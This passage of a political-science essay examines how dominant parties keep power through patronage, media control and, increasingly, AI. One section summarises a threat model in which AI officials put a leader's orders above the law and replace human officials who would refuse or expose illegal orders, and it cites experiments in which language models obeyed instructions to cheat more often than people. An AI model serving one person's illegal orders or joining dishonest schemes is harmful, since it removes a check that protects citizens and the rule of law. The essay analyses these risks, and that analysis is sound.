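These cases only partly support Magaloni's theory, because four of the six splits followed a landslide, which should have discouraged them. One reason is that politicians care about the next election, and a past landslide may no longer predict its result. Mexico's debt crisis, for example, broke out weeks after the 1982 election. Reuter and Gandhi's finding that desertions become more likely when incomes fall fits this explanation. South Africa's electoral system also makes leaving less risky, because it awards seats in proportion to votes, with no minimum share required. A politician there can leave the ANC and stay in parliament even with no hope of governing.

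The theory is better at explaining who leaves. In most of these cases, the leader had dismissed, expelled or passed over the people who left. (Péter Magyar, whose party defeated Fidesz in 2026, also came from the ruling party's circle.) When a leader takes away loyal members' prospects, other members have less reason to believe in their own.

### An argument about AI officials

A party with AI officials would face fewer refusals than the PRI or the ANC did. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explore the possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with sudden seizures of power, but they also discuss elected leaders who remove checks on themselves gradually. For a civil service, the argument is roughly this:

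1. Rulers depend on subordinates, who can refuse orders, use their own judgement in carrying them out, or expose them.
2. AI becomes able to do those subordinates' work.
3. Governments replace many of them with AI, whether to save money or to gain control.
4. AI systems can put one leader's orders above the law, and leaders have both the motive and the authority to demand this.
5. Courts, legislatures and AI developers fail to prevent it.

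If all five are true, a leader no longer has to worry about officials who refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially concerned about bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

They don't think AI will obey leaders blindly by default, and they expect pressure to make government systems follow the law. But the law can be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and somebody has to decide beforehand which of them the system should follow. They also expect less scrutiny during a war or an emergency. They are writing about AI more capable than top human experts, far beyond what existed in April 2025.

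The first premise is strong, especially for orders that must stay secret. Suppose an illegal order requires 200 officials, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI carries out most of the order and only ten people know about it, the chance falls to just under 10%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but the risk of exposure clearly depends on how many people are involved.

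The fourth premise is more doubtful, because today's AI systems refuse some orders, as Claude did for some government users. But within months the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude in its classified work, and no government could replace its civil service that quickly. All copies of a model also have the same training, so a ruling party would need the cooperation of one developer instead of thousands of officials. If the developer refused, though, the party could not bribe or threaten the copies one by one.

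Some experimental evidence suggests that AI is more compliant than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people tell either a human or a language model how to report die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models obeyed more often than the humans. Explicit bans on cheating reduced this but did not reliably stop it. Those models are now old, and lying about dice is very different from rigging a tender. Still, a party would probably get more obedience from a system like these than from Maseko or Jonas.

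### What governments have automated

Most government AI so far drafts, summarises, translates or flags cases for officials, who still sign the decisions. The best-known attempt to go further is in Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama's Socialist Party won its fourth election in a row in May 2025. That September Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over public tenders and free them of corruption. Rama was legally responsible for it. Such a system also depends on the people who build it and choose its instructions. Three months after the appointment, the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest because prosecutors suspected her of rigging tenders.

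In early 2025, the US government used AI to make some judgements that officials would otherwise have made. The Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending, used a language model to select contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. ProPublica found that the tool read only the beginning of each contract and valued some small ones at $34 million. Veterans Affairs said its staff reviewed the tool's choices before cancelling any contracts, so officials still made the final decisions.

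Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the clearest case of a calculation replacing officials' judgment, though it did not use AI. Officials used to check a welfare recipient's actual earnings before deciding that she owed money. Under Robodebt, the government instead took her yearly income and assumed that she had earned it evenly across the year. It wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on these cases, warned her superiors in 2017 that the method was unfair, and later told a royal commission that she had had little effect. The old procedure required an official like her to examine each debt, but the new one could continue without her agreement. The scheme ended after the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful.

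*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over individual cases, for example in Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Discretion moved from the officials who met the public to the people who designed the systems. Advanced AI could extend this shift to decisions that no fixed formula can handle, such as which company to inspect or which bid is best.

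None of these cases involves AI officials loyal to a party, and leaders who want more obedient staff still mostly replace the people they have. The Trump administration cut the federal workforce by roughly a tenth in 2025, mainly through resignations and dismissals. In February 2026 it issued a rule that makes about 50,000 officials in policy posts easier to dismiss, which it says will make them accountable to the elected president. A government that can dismiss officials this easily needs AI less to make them obey, but it still has to find replacements who can do the work.

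### Public jobs as a reward

Replacing officials with AI would also take away one of the main rewards a dominant party can offer. A public job ties its holder, and often the holder's whole family, to the party. Italy's Christian Democrats had fewer such jobs to give out in the years before their collapse, and so would the ANC if it replaced officials with AI. Public employees make up much of the membership of COSATU, the trade union federation allied with the party. In 2016 a government inquiry found that COSATU's teachers' union effectively controlled education departments in six of the nine provinces, and that people were selling teaching posts. About a third of South Africa's workforce is unemployed, so a dismissed clerk would struggle to find other work and might well turn to the EFF or MK.

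Fewer posts would also weaken the party's hold over politicians. In the earlier example, suppose automation halves a loyal politician's chance of office, n, from 0.5 to 0.25. Loyalty is then worth about 8 instead of 16, and he leaves once his chance of winning exceeds 18% rather than 26%. So while AI could make refusals by officials rarer, it could also make elite splits more likely, unless it made the party much harder to beat.

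A party could try to avoid this by separating the reward from the work. In the past, one appointment gave a supporter a salary and also put a loyal person in charge of decisions. With AI, the party could keep paying the supporter and let software decide on permits. This would cost more, because the party would pay for both the salary and the software. It might also earn less loyalty, since a post is worth less to someone who can no longer speed up permits for friends or in return for bribes.

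A ruling party would lose less patronage by automating selectively. Teachers, nurses and street sweepers make up much of the public payroll, and they seldom have the chance to block an illegal order. Auditors, tax inspectors and contract officers are far fewer, but their refusals matter much more. A party that used AI to replace only this second group would keep most of its patronage and remove many of the officials best placed to expose its wrongdoing.

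Challengers could recruit the people who lost their jobs. A dismissed auditor knows how the ministry hides money and has less to lose by talking. AI may also help politicians who leave the party, because it can now do much of the work of the speechwriters and budget analysts they usually leave behind. It can't give them a place on the ballot, which Cárdenas got from small parties that already had one.

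### Would AI serve the party or its leader?

AI could strengthen a leader and weaken his party at the same time. In Magaloni's theory, a ruler lets the party distribute offices because he needs people to win elections, run ministries and watch for plots. If software did much of this work, he would have less reason to keep the party's promises. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe an extreme case in which a leader eventually replaces even the allies who helped him take power.

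Mexico's ruling party secured the cooperation of ambitious politicians by limiting its leader's time in office. In 1928 an assassin killed General Álvaro Obregón, who had just won a second term as president. Plutarco Elías Calles, who founded the party the following year, persuaded the other revolutionary strongmen to join by ruling out re-election, including his own. From 1934 every president served a single six-year term, with enormous power that included choosing his successor. An ambitious politician who missed his chance could wait six years for another, which was safer than rebelling.

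Whether AI would disturb such an arrangement depends on whose orders it follows. A system that obeys whoever lawfully holds the presidency would pass to the next president along with the army and the tax office. It might make each president stronger, but the rotation could continue. If the system obeyed one particular person, he would still control it after his term, or could use it to avoid leaving. Mexican officials used to shift their loyalty to the next president once they knew who he would be, but this system would keep obeying the old one. A party that wants to govern for seventy years therefore has as much reason to fear such a system as the opposition does.

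South Africa's ANC has removed two presidents, Thabo Mbeki in 2008 and Zuma in 2018. Its national executive told them to resign, and both knew that parliament could vote them out if they refused. AI officials would not take away parliament's power to do this, but a president who controlled those officials could fill key posts without the party's deployment committee. Zuma may already have bypassed the committee when choosing human officials. The DA's own court papers described the heads of the transport company Transnet and the tax service as his personal choices. The judges counted this against the DA, because it had not shown that the committee or its policy had anything to do with those appointments.

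Senior politicians would have good reason to resist AI that obeys only the leader, and would do best to resist while he still needs them. They might not notice the threat in time, because each new system for permits or contracts would look like ordinary modernisation. In the past, dictators without a strong party usually lost power sooner than those with one, but they were often overthrown by their own generals and ministers. A leader with AI officials would have fewer such people to fear.

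## Controlling news and persuading voters

A leaked document does a ruling party little harm unless somebody publishes it, so dominant parties had good reason to control the news. Most concentrated on the outlets that most voters read or watched and left many small critical ones alone.

### Newsprint, advertising and Televisa in Mexico

For about half a century, the Mexican government controlled the supply of newsprint through PIPSA, a state company founded in 1935. PIPSA sold newsprint to newspapers cheaply and on credit, and could withdraw that credit from publishers who caused trouble. Many papers had few readers and depended on state advertising, some of which they printed as ordinary news. In 1982 President José López Portillo withdrew government advertising from the critical magazine *Proceso*, saying he did not pay people to hit him. *Proceso* had enough readers to survive without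 the advertising.

Television reached far more voters. The private company Televisa had almost no competition until 1993, when the government sold the state channels that became TV Azteca. Televisa needed the government to renew its broadcasting licences, and its owner, Emilio Azcárraga Milmo, called himself a soldier of the PRI. During its long rule, the PRI received more than 80% of the media time given to political parties in election campaigns.

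From 1994, Mexico's election authority measured party coverage on the main radio and television news programmes. It found a rough balance between the three largest parties, although news programmes in the states still favoured the PRI in 1997. In the 2000 campaign, which the PRI lost, radio and television gave the parties about 2,650 hours. The PRI got 40% of that time, the PAN-led coalition 27% and the PRD-led coalition 20%.

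Hughes and Lawson analysed 93 television news programmes from the 2000 campaign and found that private stations were generally more balanced than public ones. Competition for viewers and the published monitoring probably mattered more than private ownership, which had not made Televisa neutral in earlier decades. Lawson writes that all three parties have received ample attention since the transition.

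It is hard to measure how many votes friendly television brought the PRI, because almost everyone received Televisa. Russia's 1999 parliamentary election allows a better test, since only some areas could receive NTV, the one national channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated that access to NTV lowered the government party's vote share by about nine percentage points.

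### Press permits in Malaysia and the argument over South Africa's broadcaster

Malaysia's government had direct legal power over newspapers. Under a 1984 law, each paper needed a permit that expired every year, and a minister could refuse to renew it. In October 1987, months after Mahathir narrowly kept the leadership of UMNO, his government arrested more than a hundred people and closed three newspapers for several months. Parliament then barred the courts from reviewing the minister's decisions on permits. The yearly renewals ended in 2012, but newspapers still needed a permit.

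Malaysia's government seldom had to close a newspaper, because parties in the ruling coalition and their associates owned most of the large ones. UMNO controlled the publisher of *Utusan Malaysia*, a leading Malay-language daily. Businessmen close to UMNO controlled the *New Straits Times* and the television channel TV3, and UMNO's main ethnic Chinese coalition partner owned *The Star*. Online news sites did not need permits, so the opposition could later use them to get around the coalition's control of the media.

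In South Africa, people disagree about whether the ANC controlled the news at all. The argument is mainly about the SABC, the public broadcaster, whose radio stations reach many rural voters in their own languages. Critics cite a 2006 inquiry, which found that the SABC's head of news had kept several critical commentators off the air. They also point to 2016, when the SABC's chief operating officer, Hlaudi Motsoeneng, banned footage of protesters destroying public property a few months before local elections. The SABC dismissed eight journalists who had objected to its editorial policy.

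But the country's broadcasting regulator ordered the SABC to lift the ban, and a court reinstated most of the journalists. The ANC lost its majorities in Johannesburg and Pretoria that August. A later inquiry found no direct link between ANC headquarters and newsroom decisions, although it judged that the party had influence there. A governing party also makes more news than its rivals, so extra coverage alone doesn't prove bias. Most plausibly, some SABC managers tried to please the party, and courts, the regulator and a critical private press limited what they could do. Televisa faced much weaker limits when the PRI was strong.

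### What Peru's government paid for silence

These examples show that ruling parties wanted control of the news, but not how much they valued it compared with control of judges or legislators. The evidence on this from Peru is unusually good because Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, made people sign contracts for their bribes and filmed them taking the money. Fujimori governed from 1990 to 2000, which is too short to meet Greene's definition of dominance, but he used many of the same methods. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses Montesinos's records to compare what he paid judges, legislators and the news media in the government's last three years.

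| Who took the bribes | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 each | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 each | About $250,000 for all judges (partly a guess) |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million each for three channels | Over $3 million |

Montesinos paid one channel $500,000 a month to let him review its news before broadcast and not to mention any candidate without his written approval. The government also gave state advertising to friendly outlets, and its spending on advertising rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999.

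McMillan and Zoido give two main reasons why television cost so much more. The first is that channel owners had more bargaining power than politicians or judges. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, so none could demand a high price. (He bought 17, five of whom stayed in their own parties as informants.) He needed three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he had to buy every widely watched channel, because any one could expose him.

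The other reason is that television can bring citizens together against a government. A person who learns of a crime by the government may do nothing if she thinks nobody else knows. Once a popular channel broadcasts it, she knows that others know too, and protesting becomes less risky. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and J is 1 if he controls the judges. They argue that

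V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0

In words, judges were worth buying only if he also had the media.

The prices alone don't prove this, since channel owners were richer than judges and far fewer in number. The way the government fell is better evidence. Montesinos had not bothered to silence *El Comercio*, a newspaper that sold about 80,000 copies, and had not bribed its cable channel, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly showed a video of him paying a congressman to change sides. The larger channels then broadcast it too, despite his threats, and Fujimori was soon in exile.

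### Who has to believe the government

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call governments like Fujimori's informational autocracies because they rely more on shaping what citizens believe than on violence. Their model divides the country into the ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. The elite can tell whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to judge from its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite says through independent media. If the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it removes him.

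An incompetent ruler can either pay the elite to keep quiet or censor the media that would carry the elite's criticism. These methods are substitutes, because a ruler who has bought the critics' silence has less need to censor them. Both make propaganda more convincing by silencing people who would contradict it. Violence against the public is a last resort. All of these methods cost money, which the ruler must raise through taxes that lower living standards.

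Economic performance still matters because voters can see their own incomes even when the government controls the news. Suppose voters think a new government has a 50% chance of being competent, and that incomes rise in 80% of years under a competent government but in only 40% under an incompetent one. After one year without a rise, voters should put the chance that the government is competent at 25%, and after two at 10%. Silencing the press prevents an exposé that could lower the figure to zero even in a good year, but it doesn't stop bad years from lowering it. Fujimori could point to real growth in his propaganda, about 4% a year in the 1990s after a decade of decline. Fidesz lost in 2026 after several stagnant years, despite its hold on much of Hungary's media.

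The model fits the PRI less well, because many Mexicans who thought the party's economic record was terrible still planned to vote for it in 1994. In a dominant-party regime, the informed elite also includes the challengers. The ruling party can gain as much from making the challengers look incompetent as from praising itself.

### How well AI persuades

Parties also try to persuade voters in conversation, but the number of skilled people willing to do this has always limited them. AI removes that limit. Researchers have tested how well AI persuades in several large experiments, in which people state their opinion, chat with an AI system that argues for one side, and then state their opinion again.

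In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told to use plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

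The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. However, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

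Two other findings from the same study are good news for challengers. Giving the AI personal information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, so a government's files on its citizens may be of little use for persuasion, even if they are useful for patronage. After extra training, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as a version of GPT-4o, so even a poor party could afford a persuasive model.

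Chatbots can also change opinions about candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature* in December 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Among roughly 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland, which had about 1,500 and 2,100 participants. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People might respond differently in a real campaign.

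AI is now also better than human experts at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

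Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why the effect on an election could be small

Even a very persuasive AI has to get people to talk to it. In these studies, researchers paid people to discuss politics for around ten minutes, which most voters would not choose to do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of reaching voters in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos and estimated a cost of $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary methods were much easier to expand. The models they tested are old by now, so the persuasiveness comparison is probably out of date,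 but it is still difficult to get voters' attention.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that a message's effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how well it persuades each of them. This could favour an incumbent. Suppose a conversation moves a voter's opinion by 10 points. A challenger that reaches 3% of voters gains an average of 0.3 points across the electorate. A government that reaches 30% of voters, for example through the app they use to claim benefits, gains 3 points, and the challenger's campaign cancels only a tenth of that. If the conversations take place many months before the vote and their effects fade as they did in the 2026 experiments, the government's 3 points shrink to less than half a point.

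When both sides have similar tools and similar access to voters, their efforts should largely cancel out. An incumbent can still gain an advantage through better access, as the PRI did with Televisa. Because the effects of persuasion fade, an incumbent that can reach voters every week would also lose less ground than a challenger that reaches them once.

The companies that make the models may gain more than either party. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that a company can decide which positions its AI will argue for, even if every party is allowed to use it. A government with leverage over a few AI companies could try to influence that decision.

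### More propaganda and cheaper censorship

AI also makes propaganda cheaper to produce, though governments already produced a lot of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 448 million social-media posts a year under false identities. Most praised the country or changed the subject instead of answering critics. With AI, a small team could now write that many posts in any language.

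Challengers can do the same at little cost, and they probably gain more from it because they start with fewer writers. But neither side gains much from posts that nobody reads. Extra posts are most useful to a government that wants to bury bad news, and it has an advantage here if it can also influence what platforms recommend.

Ruling parties and their opponents have much less equal access to censorship. Montesinos had staff transcribe television news around the clock and record how much time each channel gave to each side. AI can do this for every station, podcast and public social-media account in a country. It can also recognise criticism that avoids obvious keywords, which used to require human readers. Only a government, or a platform acting for it, can remove what the AI finds.

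Censorship can work without being complete. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Roberts showing that small obstacles deter many people from looking for information, even if determined users can get round them. So a government may not need to delete a report if it can slow its spread for three days before an election.

A ruling party needs power over the platforms to use AI in this way. Malaysia's government could enforce newspaper permits because it could stop a printing press, but it had no similar hold over foreign websites. Since January 2025, Malaysia has required social-media and messaging services with at least eight million users there to hold a licence. The government says the aim is to fight scams, child abuse and other online harms. A later government could use the same licences to demand political filtering, as earlier ones used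 press permits. Challengers could move to smaller services, but they would lose contact with the voters they most need to reach, who don't follow politics closely.

### Chatbots that learn from state media

People increasingly get news by asking a chatbot, and governments can influence the answers without contacting the company that made it. AI models learn from enormous collections of text from the internet, which include state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, traced this effect in several steps:

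1. They searched a public training collection and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that overlapped with media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. This was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.
2. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from these media. The models, which according to Fortune (2026) included versions of Claude and GPT-4, completed 3–10% of them.
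3. They trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.
4. They asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. Human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75% of comparisons.
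5. They repeated the comparison for 37 countries and found that models favoured the government more in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

The training experiment is strong evidence that state media can change a model's answers. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence because countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways. The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated them on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. The newer models had memorised even more of the state-media phrases.

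Chatbots that search the web can also cite state media. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) found that AI systems tend to favour a country's state-controlled outlets in their citations when asked in that country's language. Citations were also up to twice as concentrated in a few outlets as ordinary web traffic. If readers follow the citations, a ruling party would need to buy fewer outlets to influence the news they see.

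Challengers can also publish text for models to learn from, but they have less money to produce it. State media are usually free to read, while independent newspapers often need subscribers and may put articles behind a paywall. No study has yet shown that a dominant party won votes this way. The effect is probably largest in languages with little independent writing online, where a model has few other sources about the government.

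### Which chatbots a government allows

China, a one-party state, goes further and regulates chatbots' answers. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the rules prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. The government began blocking ChatGPT the same year. According to CEIAS, 611 AI services had registered by November 2025.

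In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%. Some answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap between the Chinese models and the others was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was the only one of the four released before the rules took effect, but Pan and Xu caution that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

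For a challenger, it matters even more whether a chatbot will help people organise. Liu and colleagues gave models requests for political help that differed only in the country named. Chinese models refused 86% of the English-language requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign country. One model, Kimi, explained how to organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities.

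The Chinese models also refused requests about organising more often than requests about opinion, 60% compared with 33%. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This fits the argument from Peru that governments have most to fear from citizens who act together. American models refused 23% of the same requests about China and none of those about foreign countries, so rules made in Beijing can't be the whole explanation.

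A dominant party copying China's system would have the same difficulty as Montesinos. If it pressed every local company to make its chatbot praise the government but left one popular foreign chatbot alone, voters could use that one instead. Blocking the foreign chatbot would be cheaper than bribing a television owner, but people who use it for work or school would notice and conclude that the government had something to hide. A licensing rule that sounds neutral and that foreign companies choose to obey would attract much less attention and suspicion.

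Challengers who run a downloadable model on their own computers escape such rules, but the millions of people who use a chatbot on their phones don't. A downloaded model may also keep the political restrictions or state-media bias of the original. Developers can reduce that bias. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, using lists of known disinformation sites and stricter checks on certain topics in Russian. A company that needs a licence from the ruling party would find it much harder to filter out that party's own newspapers.

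## Hungary in 2026: a dominant party campaigns with AI and loses

Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, already had the support of a large pro-government press when it added AI to its campaign for the election of 12 April 2026. According to *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), no government in the European Union had used deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings) on such a scale before. Fidesz lost by almost twenty percentage points to Tisza, a party that had become a serious force only two years earlier.

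### The system Fidesz built

Fidesz came to power under Viktor Orbán in 2010. Each of its four straight victories gave it two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes how the party used this majority to rewrite the electoral system and fill senior posts in the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator. Fidesz could meet the two-thirds requirement without the agreement between parties that the requirement should have forced. The same requirement then made the party's choices hard for a later majority to reverse.

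Hungarians elect 106 of their 199 legislators in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national lists. This system favours the largest party. In 2022 Fidesz won 135 seats (68%) with 54% of the vote. In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the districts without an independent commission. Some redrawing was necessary because people had moved, but many people who spoke to international observers thought the new boundaries helped Fidesz.

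Owners allied with the government controlled much of the media. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the OSCE (a European security organisation), reported the effect on campaign coverage in its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of news airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza received 29%, mostly negative. Two private channels, RTL and ATV, were balanced. The government also sent citizens messages that echoed Fidesz's campaign, using personal data they had given to state programmes. ODIHR concluded that candidates could campaign freely and voters had a real choice, but that there was "no level playing field".

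### War scenes, a straitjacket and a forged programme

Most of the campaign's AI videos attacked Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, or warned that his party would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Many came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), which campaigned for the government.

| Posted | Content | Posted by | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Cartoon about Tisza's supposed domestic plans | NEM | 28 million |
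| 17 October 2025 | Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
| 28 October 2025 | Magyar announcing pension cuts, in words other people had spoken | Orbán's political director | 500,000 |
| 31 October 2025 | Magyar and a colleague taking a young man from his home to be a soldier | NEM | 10 million |
| December 2025 | A "Tisza Santa Claus" with harmful gifts for a family | NEM | 17 million |
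| 4 February 2026 | The head of the European Commission phoning Magyar with instructions | Orbán and NEM | 5.5 million |
| 18–19 February 2026 | A captured soldier's execution while his daughter waits at home | Fidesz | 1.5 million |

These figures overstate the audience because they include repeat views. The Santa Claus video's 17 million views, in a country with 8.1 million voters, came from at least 1.9 million different people. AI made NEM's most popular videos cheap to produce, but NEM still paid to promote them to a large audience.

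AI also wrote a fake programme for Tisza, according to *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues. Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a disinformation researcher, says that Fidesz created the programme and leaked it to the news site Index, which reported that Tisza was planning a large tax rise (Desmarais 2026, *'Fabricating proof'*). The supposed plans included taxes on cats and dogs. *Hungary's 2026 Election* also reports that every household received a tabloid newspaper about the programme's promises, despite a court ruling.

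The opposition had the same AI tools but used them less. A news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller opposition party, posted six realistic AI videos that mocked Hungarian voters living abroad. Magyar and several colleagues posted AI-generated *Time* magazine covers of themselves. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) finds that Tisza relied on ordinary distortions, such as a false claim that the prices of some products had risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010.

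### The result, and what voters thought of the videos

Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk took the remaining six. Turnout was a record 79.6%.

The best evidence on how voters saw the AI campaign comes from a survey that the polling company Medián conducted for Political Capital, a Hungarian think tank critical of Orbán. Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March. As Demény and colleagues first reported, 73% of respondents said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. About 90% considered this use of AI unacceptable. Of those who had seen such videos, 52% had been unsure at least once whether one was real, and 37% had believed one and later learned that it was fake.

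Political Capital's post-election study gives the 73% as a share of social-media users, but the original report gives it as a share of everyone interviewed. The original is probably right, since the sample represented all adults. The original report is less clear about the 37%. In one place it gives the figure as a share of "respondents", while Krekó and colleagues later apply it to people who had encountered deepfakes. If Krekó and colleagues are right, about 27% of all adults had been fooled and found out. People who never found out could not report it, so the total share who were fooled may be higher.

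Voters can resent a video and still be frightened by it, so their disapproval doesn't prove that the videos failed. Polls about the war are more informative. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports that 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine, with Western help, was trying to draw Hungary into the war. Most Fidesz voters (78%) believed the claim, but only 23% of undecided voters did, and they were the voters the party most needed to persuade.

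But nobody compared voters who saw the videos with similar voters who did not. Political Capital has interpreted the evidence in two ways. Its April study, *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), took Fidesz's 36% of the vote as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact. Its post-election study concluded that the AI content mostly reinforced what people already thought. Fidesz might have done even worse without that content.

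The quality of the material may also have mattered. In Teczár's (2026) interview *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, the media researcher Ágnes Urbán argues that Fidesz started using AI too early and too cheaply. One image showed a German politician leading Magyar on a leash, which few voters could have mistaken for a photograph. More convincing fakes might work better. As far as is known, the campaign also did not rely on one-to-one conversations like those that changed people's opinions in the persuasion experiments.

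### Why Fidesz lost

Magyar had worked inside the Fidesz system and been married to one of its justice ministers. He broke with the government in 2024, the year of a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse in a children's home. Tisza won 30% of the vote in that June's European election. Magyar told former Fidesz voters that the party had betrayed them, and did not ask them to apologise for supporting it. Several older opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote.

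In a June 2025 poll, 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Until then Fidesz had looked unbeatable, as the PRI once did. The poll came months before the earliest video in the table and before Meta and Google stopped political advertising, so neither the videos nor the end of advertising can explain how Tisza took the lead. They could still help explain why Fidesz failed to recover.

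Hungary's economy had stagnated, inflation had been exceptionally high and public services were getting worse. Urbán now thinks that she and others may have overestimated the effect of propaganda, since some analysts predicted the result fairly well from economic data alone. Péter Krekó, who directs Political Capital, gives propaganda more weight. In *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, Demeny and Krekó (2026) point out that Hungary had similar problems before earlier elections, when the government successfully blamed them on migrants, Brussels or Ukraine. Most plausibly, voters left Fidesz because of their living standards and because Magyar gave them a party they thought could replace it.

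Tisza also organised locally on a large scale, which AI cannot easily replace. *Breaking the Spell* (D-Hub, 2026), a report by supporters of democracy movements, counts more than 2,500 semi-independent local groups, known as Tisza islands, and over 700 towns and villages that Magyar visited. Turnout rose by about nine points from 2022, which fits the view that local campaigning mattered. But a close contest would also raise turnout, and nobody has compared places with a Tisza island to similar places without one.

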